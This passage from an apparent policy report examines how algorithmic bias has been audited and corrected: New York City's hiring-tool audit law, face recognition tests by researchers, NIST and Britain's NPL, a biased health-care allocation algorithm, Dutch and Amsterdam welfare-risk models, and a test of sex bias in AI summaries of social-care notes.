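Trying many prompts is cheap, however. With 1,200 pairs and 40 combinations of company, job and instructions, a tester would send 96,000 CVs to the model. If each CV came to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) and each reply to 200, the bill would be about $2,300 at Anthropic's November prices for Fable 5.2. The staff time needed to collect suitable CVs, write realistic prompts and interpret the gaps would cost far more, but the tester could reuse most of that work on every new model.

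## What New York City's required hiring audits found

Only an employer's own records can show that a neutral-looking rule is rejecting more women than men, and most employers have no duty to check. Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to hire an auditor to check every year and to publish the results. The city's law is the best-documented test of compulsory bias audits, and therefore of how well deployers can find bias when they are required to look for it.

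### What an employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

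The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors, so employers and vendors choose their own. The employer is responsible for the audit even when a vendor built the software and holds most of the data.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, issued rules in 2023 that limited it to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule a person's conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one need an audit, because it gives the score more weight than any other criterion.

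### Two measures and no pass mark

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's. Auditors make these comparisons for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit contains 23 ratios.

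The law sets no minimum for any of the 23 ratios. The city's rules give an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have a ratio of 0.58, and Asian women, of whom 3 in 12 score above the median, have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post those results and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

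The scoring rate can also understate disparities in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, with scores that follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of women and 54% of men score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, about 4% of the women and 6% of the men get interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.66, but the published audit would still report 0.85.

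Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Auditing the Audits*, the fullest study of the law's results. They want auditors to report gaps at every point in the range of scores. They also cite Giulio Filippi and colleagues, who in 2023, before enforcement began, proposed measures that take better account of cut-offs.

### What 116 audits reported

The department keeps no public collection of audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them on the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Each audit covers one tool used for one kind of job. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stricter audits, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

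Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The researchers also counted each tool's results by race, by sex, and by race and sex combined as separate sets, and 23% of these sets included a ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios were in comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern in which groups did worse.

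Many of the groups are very small, so the 53% does not show that half of these tools discriminate. In another of the city's invented examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, but one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. If a tool selected half of all applicants without favouring anyone, a group of 17 would fall below four-fifths of that rate by chance about one time in six. An audit with several groups of that size will often contain a low ratio even if the tool is fair.

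The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This prevents some false alarms, but as a result many audits give no ratio for Native Hawaiian or Native American applicants.

The 116 audits also overlap. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from different employers. They think it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted some results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. DCI Consulting Group had audited the tools for all four companies. The law permits employers to share results this way, but a single result, good or bad, may therefore count several times in the calculation of the 53%.

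Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these were DCI's audits for the same four companies, in which the comparison group was not always the one with the highest rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every group's ratio. If a group's selection rate is 40%, its ratio is 0.89 against a comparison group at 45%, but 0.73 against the true highest group at 55%.

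The standard calculation gave a reversed result for two tools that checked applicants' tests for signs of cheating, because being "selected" was bad for the applicant. If such a tool flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, the group flagged less often gets a ratio of 0.5 and appears to be disadvantaged. The researchers left both tools out of their analysis of ratios.

### Invented applicants and pooled employers

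Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, meaning any data not from the tool's use on real applicants. For the other 9%, the researchers couldn't tell which kind was used. The city allows test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has not defined that phrase or said what the test data should be like.

Some auditors used this freedom poorly. One report used applicant scores from a random-number generator, so any gaps between groups were random and didn't reflect how the tool would have treated real people. In another report, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. A third, based entirely on test data, presented its results on a dashboard where every light was green.

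Real data can also mislead, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers. Suppose a large employer uses a tool on 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants and selects 500 of each. A small employer uses it with different settings on 100 of each and selects 20 Black and 50 white applicants, so its selection rate for Black applicants is 0.40 times its rate for white applicants. Pooling the data raises that ratio to 0.95 (520 of 1,100 Black applicants and 550 of 1,100 white applicants), and the small employer may post that figure as its audit result.

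An employer may rely on the pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. The employers in the pool don't need to be hiring for the same kind of job. The pymetrics study described earlier suggests that mixing jobs matters in practice, because the overall ratio there was good even though the ratios for some individual positions were much lower.

Readers usually cannot tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit on its website. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

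### Applicants whose race or sex nobody knows

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to guess race or sex, which avoids the errors the ICO found in Britain, where companies inferred ethnicity from names. But auditors leave applicants with missing data out of the ratios and report only how many there were.

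Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far those missing people could move each result. They took one group at a time and assumed that every unknown applicant belonged to it. If the tool had rejected all of them, the group's selection rate would be as low as possible, and if it had selected all of them, as high as possible:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

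They then divided both limits by the most selected group's selection rate, which they held constant. Suppose a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, the group of another 50 applicants is unknown, and the most selected group's rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
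|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All belong to the group, all rejected | 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All belong to the group, all selected | 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Half belong to the group, all of those rejected | 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Half belong to the group, all of those selected | 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52 | 1.04 |

The true ratio could therefore lie between 0.53 and 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 would mean that the group had a higher rate than the group the auditor compared it with.

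When the researchers applied this method to the real audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. The share fell to 28% under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the table, the rows in which half the unknown applicants belong to the group use this assumption for two groups of equal size.

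The 70% is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many tools fail. The same missing people can't belong to every group at once, so the low ratios couldn't all occur together, and a real tool is unlikely to have rejected all of them. The researchers say their first assumption is unlikely to hold. They also doubt the milder one, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who give it. Even the 28% assumes the worst about whom the tool rejected. The two figures do show that when many applicants are missing from a published ratio, a result just above 0.8 is weak evidence that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

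Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows how many applicants of unknown race its tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50 in the example, then in the worst case all 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and none of the 20 selected ones do. The group's selection rate is then 40 ÷ 130, and the ratio is 0.62. In the best case, only the 20 selected applicants belong to the group, and the ratio is 1.0. The researchers recommend that future laws require auditors to report how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which Local Law 144 does not require.

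### Why another study found that 96% of ratios passed

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the finding that half the audits contained a low ratio. It examined the first audits that employers posted, about five months after enforcement began, and found 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8.

A 4% rate of low ratios is compatible with low ratios in 53% of audits, because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits. An audit with 23 ratios counts toward the 53% if at least one of them is low. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, that would happen in about 61% of such audits (1 − 0.96^23). This is only a rough illustration, because the same applicants appear in several ratios, so the ratios aren't independent, and the two studies covered different sets of audits.

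An employer would be wrong to cite the 96% as evidence that hiring tools are nearly always fair, as would a campaigner who cited the 53% as evidence that half are biased. An applicant would learn more from the size of the gap for their own group, the number of people it is based on and the cut-off the employer uses.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the high pass rate also reflects employers' considerable control over which results the public sees.

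### Employers that posted nothing

For the same study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. The law probably doesn't cover much of that software.

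No one can say how many of the employers that posted no audit broke the law. An employer may post nothing because it uses no such tool, has never heard of the law, or has decided that its managers give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have carried out an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have posted one.

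Employers also have a financial reason not to publish results. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations. Each day counts as a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year would lead to at most about $547,500 in fines. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring one. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish bad results. An employer expecting poor figures might reasonably prefer to risk a fine, particularly if the city rarely imposes one.

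The published audits therefore probably overrepresent tools that performed well. If so, the worst tools are missing from both studies, and nobody can tell from public records how many there are.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, it called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

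The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. Both work for DCI, which has conducted some of the audits required by the law, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

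The 17 possible violations are unproven, but the comparison still shows a lot about the department's checks because both sides reviewed the same documents. The department had mostly not followed its own written procedure for such reviews, and had not consulted the city's technology office. It had also taken its 32 companies from lists that university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Every company on those lists had already published an audit, so the review could not have caught an employer that had ignored the law.

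The department relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). State auditors made test calls to the city's information line with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a reliable phone line might not have produced many more complaints, because applicants who receive no notice can't know that software scored their applications.

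The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to go beyond complaints. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints, closer review of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, study why complaints were so rare, or investigate all 17 possible violations. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. State auditors concluded that it had this power but seldom used it, so the refusal is a matter of policy and money rather than legal authority.

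### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner a few weeks later. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to companies, predicts more aggressive and more technical investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which would let the department ask an employer how much weight it really gives a score.

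The same account lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and customer service, so the new staff will have to divide their attention between hiring tools and other issues. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. It isn't yet clear whether this has led to any penalty under Local Law 144. In mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and the state's auditors described such actions as rare.

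City legislators have mostly pursued related measures instead of changing the audit law itself. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools and other algorithms affect employees. A council bill from the spring would create an office to take complaints about AI through an online portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement. That office could fix the problem of misrouted calls. But neither measure, as described, would stop employers from deciding for themselves whether they need an audit, or require them to act on bad audit results.

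### What the audits catch and what they miss

At their best, these audits show differences in how a tool has treated thousands of real applicants of different races, which a test of a model can't do. Before the law, employers and vendors had little reason to publish low ratios under their own names, but some now have. Those figures could give a lawyer, a journalist or the Commission on Human Rights a reason to look closer.

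The city required audits to test only for differences by race and sex, and almost no auditor also tested for disability, age or pregnancy. An employer whose software rejected every older applicant could publish an audit showing no disparities, as long as rejection rates were equal across race and sex. The main surviving claim in the Workday case is about applicants over 40, and the law doesn't require audits to measure differences by age.

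The audits leave out people who never applied. The city counts only people who have applied for a specific job, so the law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or chooses whom to invite to apply. A tool could exclude most women at that stage, then treat the few who applied the same as men, and the audit would show a ratio of 1. The audits also don't follow applicants through the rest of the hiring process, where a second tool or a recruiter may widen or close a gap.

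No employer or vendor is known to have changed or withdrawn a hiring tool because of a result published under Local Law 144. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid such tools altogether, even without enforcement. But those employers were reacting to the duty to audit, not to evidence that a tool was biased, and they may have gone back to human recruiters whose bias nobody measures.

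Some tools may also have improved without the published audits showing it. A vendor that expects an audit can test its tool privately, correct a fault and then publish a good result, which is how a successful law might work. It can also try several datasets and publish the most flattering result, and outsiders can't tell which it did. Gerchick and colleagues tried to follow tools over time but found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of those successors appeared to reuse the earlier period's data. Others used newer data, but without version numbers the researchers often couldn't tell whether a different ratio meant a different tool or different applicants.

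They recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, include the tool's version number and the dates of the data, and keep old audits online. An outsider could then see if a vendor reported a low ratio one year, released a new version, and reported a better ratio on new applicants the next. New York's law has produced no such public record for any tool.

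## What independent tests caught, and what was fixed afterwards

There is better public evidence about face-analysis software because researchers tested some of the same products twice. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. Like any customer, the researchers could submit photos and see the answers, but could not see how the software worked. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin type, and counted the mistakes for each group.

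All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of them, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, points out that the gaps were larger when the researchers looked at sex and skin colour together than when they looked at each separately.

### Companies that researchers named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos.

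| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Error on darker-skinned women, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies improved within months of being publicly named, while two competitors, Amazon and Kairos, were still selling products about as bad as those in the original study. This suggests that publicity caused the improvement. But the comparison is small, and Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, since nobody had tested them in this way before. *Saving Face* (2020), which used celebrity photos instead, adds some support. Clarifai, the only company in that study whose gender software nobody had publicly audited, had notably larger gaps than its competitors.

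Neither *Gender Shades* nor the re-test counted people the software had harmed. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Recognition software measures how similar two photos are, so a product can do badly at one and well at the other. Journalists and campaigners often cited *Gender Shades* as proof that face recognition was biased, but it had not tested face recognition.

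### What the US standards agency found

NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The developers submitted their software, and NIST ran it on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from police, visa, immigration and border records, and few outsiders could have assembled such a collection.

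The tests counted false positives, where an algorithm matched photos of two different people, and false negatives, where it failed to match two photos of the same person. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than 100. In the visa and immigration photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the gap depends heavily on the faces used in training.

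Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. NIST notes in its summary that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. There is therefore little reason to worry that making results more equal would reduce accuracy here, because every comparison has a right answer and better software gets more of them right for everyone.

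NIST has kept testing algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics* has a public table of how their two error rates vary by age, sex and race. NIST updated the table in March 2025, the same month it removed "AI fairness" from its research agreement. A police force can use the table to avoid buying a biased product, but NIST cannot require it to. The algorithms NIST tests are also prototypes, so a buyer may get a different version.

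### The test of Britain's police database

British police can search about 19 million photos taken of people in custody, and they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture from, say, a shop camera, and software made by Cognitec lists the photos that most resemble it. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test this software.

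For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers and added one photo of each to a set of about 180,000 real custody photos. They searched for the volunteers, then removed the added photos and searched again, so any match in the second search was false. The software gives each match a similarity score and returns only matches at or above a threshold set by the user.

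| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, white people | False matches, Asian people | False matches, Black people | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

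The same software can therefore look fair or badly biased depending on one setting. The figures for Black women come from only 60 volunteers, so their true rate at a setting of 0.80 could be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the 0.1% for white women.

A false match harms someone whose photo is in the database, who may become a suspect because they resemble the person in the picture. NPL estimated which groups these people would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women made up 1% of arrests in the figures NPL used, but 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. This exaggerates the problem in one respect, because NPL's database held equal numbers of photos from six groups, while the real one presumably has a much smaller share of Black women. But the test was also easier than real police searches, because the real database is about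 100 times larger and shop cameras take worse pictures.

The Home Office published these results on 4 December 2025, but police had known about the problem for more than a year. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs what happened from internal police documents. Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned of NPL's findings, and the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The following month it reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

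At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The documents, as Wilding and Boffey quote them, don't show how many of the lost matches would have been correct and how many would have pointed to innocent people. With NPL's clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of correct matches and removed most of the false ones. Blurred pictures score lower, so the change probably lost more correct matches in practice. The police lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm", according to DESIblitz.

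The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office has said that at the police's setting, the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time. In NPL's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups are large.

The data protection regulator did not know about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The government's case for leaving bias to regulators depends on regulators learning of such problems.

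By the time the results came out, police had reissued their guidance and the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test of the replacement says it can search accurately at settings where results do not differ significantly between groups. Police might have reduced the problem sooner by updating their existing software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that several later versions had significantly less bias.

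Nearly a year later, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know they had to corroborate a match before acting on it. The Home Office had promised legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards the week before, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police had already paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

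### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, police in the United States had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The true number could be higher, because suspects often never learn that police used face recognition. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy photo.

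By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody has counted the people they questioned. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that police and crime commissioners said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

Most of the known American arrests happened after *Gender Shades* and the NIST report, so published tests did not prevent them. Grother and colleagues suggest this is partly because investigators often set no threshold, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is among them. Differences in false positive rates then no longer matter, and the outcome depends on which face an officer picks from the list. In 2024 Detroit's police settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man they had wrongly arrested.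 They agreed not to arrest people on the basis of a face recognition result alone, a rule that protects people from a bad match whatever its cause.

Campaigners also doubt that better software is the answer. Writing for the digital-rights group EFF, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police face recognition is too dangerous even if it is fully accurate. A bias test can't settle that argument, and a good result may encourage police to use the technology more.

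### Cost in place of illness

In health care, researchers found a fault that an ordinary bias audit would have missed. Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product. A large hospital had given them the software's scores and the medical records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, so they could compare each patient's score with how ill the patient was.

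The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same help.

The software did not use race. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. Suppose each condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's annual costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's, and the programme takes anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. A Black patient would then need five conditions to qualify, while a white patient would need four. The predictions are accurate for both, so a developer who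 checked only accuracy would miss this disparity.

A name-swap test would find nothing either, because the software doesn't use names. The impact ratio would be misleading, because Black people were about 12% of the patients but 17.7% of those automatically put forward. That gives white patients an impact ratio of about 0.64, which under the four-fifths rule would suggest that the software favoured Black patients. It put them forward at a higher rate because more of them were seriously ill, but it still put forward far fewer than their illness warranted. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had had equal access, 46.5% of those put forward would have been Black.

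The researchers contacted the company, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same fault. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. Together they built a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fault could therefore be corrected, but this result doesn't show how many hospitals received the correction. Nobody knows how many patients had already missed out. The researchers estimated that such tools affect the care of about 200 million Americans a year, but that figure covers everyone the industry scores, including people who lost nothing.

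### Dutch benefits, before and after

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when nobody tests the software. From 2013 the tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with high scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials demanded full repayment from many parents over small mistakes such as a missing signature, which left families with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

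No outsider had access to the software at the time. A parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years, mainly by working through individual cases. The data protection authority, which could demand records, concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

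A bias test in 2013 could have revealed within days that the software used nationality. It would not have prevented all the harm, because the law was harsh and officials also pursued whole groups of parents without using the software. Nobody has established how many of the victims the software's scores had singled out.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. The city left out nationality and sex, used 15 other characteristics, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It tested the model for bias before using it. It later gave its data to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, which published a detailed account in June 2025.

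The city's test showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. To correct this, the developers gave some past cases more weight than others during training. In a standard version of this method, each case gets the weight:

weight = number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ number observed

Suppose 1,000 past investigations covered 400 migrants and 600 other people, and investigators found a problem in 240 cases in each group. That is 48% of all cases, so if problems were equally common in both groups, the expected numbers would be 192 and 288. Each migrant's case with a problem therefore gets a weight of 192 ÷ 240 = 0.8, and each case with a problem in the other group gets 288 ÷ 240 = 1.2. The model then learns less from the cases where officials found a problem with a migrant, which makes sense if officials had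 investigated migrants too readily.

The correction seemed to work on past cases. But when the city tried the model on new applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was not clearly better at finding real problems. The city then abandoned the model. Weights that suit past applicants may not suit new ones, and the city knew the outcome only for people officials had chosen to investigate.

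Testing did not produce a fair model in this case, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who can also be biased. But it revealed the problem early enough to limit the harm to a short trial, whereas the tax authority learned that its system was unfair only through a national scandal.

### No comparable case for a language model

There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which outsiders found bias in a language model in use, identified people it had harmed, and saw the bias corrected. The closest case concerns English councils, many of which use AI to summarise social workers' notes. In August 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics published a test using real notes about 617 people receiving care from a London council. Rickman swapped the sex of the person in each set of notes, had several models summarise both versions, and compared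 29,616 pairs of summaries.

In its summaries, Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and in stronger terms than women's. It might describe a man with poor mobility as having complex needs, and a woman with the same notes as managing well despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. If social workers relied on Gemma's summaries, women could receive less care than equally ill men.

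Google responded that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was already in its third. The company may have fixed the fault by then, but nobody has shown that it did. Councils rarely say which model they use, so nobody knows whether any woman lost care because of the fault. To find out, a researcher would need to know which model each council used and when, and compare the model's summaries with the care people received.

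### What made correction possible

Testers of the face-analysis and health software could check each answer against the truth, because they knew who was in each photo or how ill each patient was. This is rarely possible in hiring, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Fairness research has therefore had its best successes in fields where errors are easiest to prove, and we should expect a lower success rate elsewhere.

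Publishing the results helped, but naming the company was not always necessary. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the health software's maker in their paper. Journalists soon identified it as Optum, but the company had already worked with the researchers on a correction. The British police test had a named vendor and clear results, yet the customer withheld the report for more than a year and the correction lasted only a month.

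How much each organization had to give up to make the correction probably mattered more. Microsoft could improve its software without losing anything, and the health company could predict something else from data it already had. The police would have had to give up leads, and they decided not to. Researchers can show a user how large the loss would be, but someone else may have to make the user accept it.

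### Would someone have found the faults anyway?

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could have tested their own products before *Gender Shades*, but they either did not or sold the products despite the results. The health company had data on millions of patients and could have found the fault in its software at any time. These cases suggest that developers often miss bias, or leave it unfixed, until an outsider looks for it. But researchers chose which cases to publish, so we can't tell from them how often developers quietly find and fix such faults.

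Victims and journalists can expose bias without researchers, as they did in the Netherlands, but only after harm has happened and only if the victims realise that something is wrong. A parent who receives a demand for €30,000 will find a lawyer, but a patient whom software never puts forward for extra care doesn't know there was anything to miss. Probably only a researcher with the hospital's records would have noticed that bias.

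Grother and colleagues list earlier studies of demographic effects, including research on gender classification, among their reasons for testing face recognition by demographic group at NIST. NIST was already measuring accuracy, so it might eventually have run these tests without the academic work, but the small academic test probably led it to run its large one sooner. A government should bear this in mind if it expects technical agencies to continue such testing after fairness research shrinks.

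NIST and NPL are both technical standards bodies, and their work also answers the objection that government scientists have no business measuring bias. NIST published error rates by group and left policymakers and buyers to decide what was acceptable. NPL went a little further and said it would call a system "equitable" if groups did not differ, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it made no practical difference to the people affected. The last condition takes some judgement, but NPL could apply it without settling what counts as discrimination.

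A safety institute has similar strengths, including secure access to software and staff who know how to design a test. Bias would be harder to measure in a general-purpose model than it was for NIST in face recognition, because many of the model's tasks have no agreed right answer. The institute could begin with tasks that do, such as summarising the same care notes for a man and a woman. The police database case suggests that it should also agree a publication date with the developer before the test begins.

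## Whether work on severe risks displaces work on bias

Critics say that work on severe risks has already drawn staff and money away from work on bias. An institute would need both to compare care summaries for men and women, for example. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Others reply that worry about one AI risk can draw attention to the rest, so that both kinds of work grow.

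*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the critics' argument. One step is that talk of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, led to more hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT came first and caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did raise investment, that wouldn't necessarily take anything away from work on present harms.

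Spending on severe risks can also displace spending on bias while both budgets are growing. Suppose a foundation gives £10 million a year to research on bias and nothing to research on severe risks, and later gives £12 million to bias and £8 million to severe risks. Funding for bias research has risen by £2 million, but if the foundation would otherwise have raised it to £15 million, the work on severe risks has displaced £3 million. Nobody can observe what the foundation would otherwise have spent, so growth in bias research weakens the critics' case without refuting it.

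### Public attention

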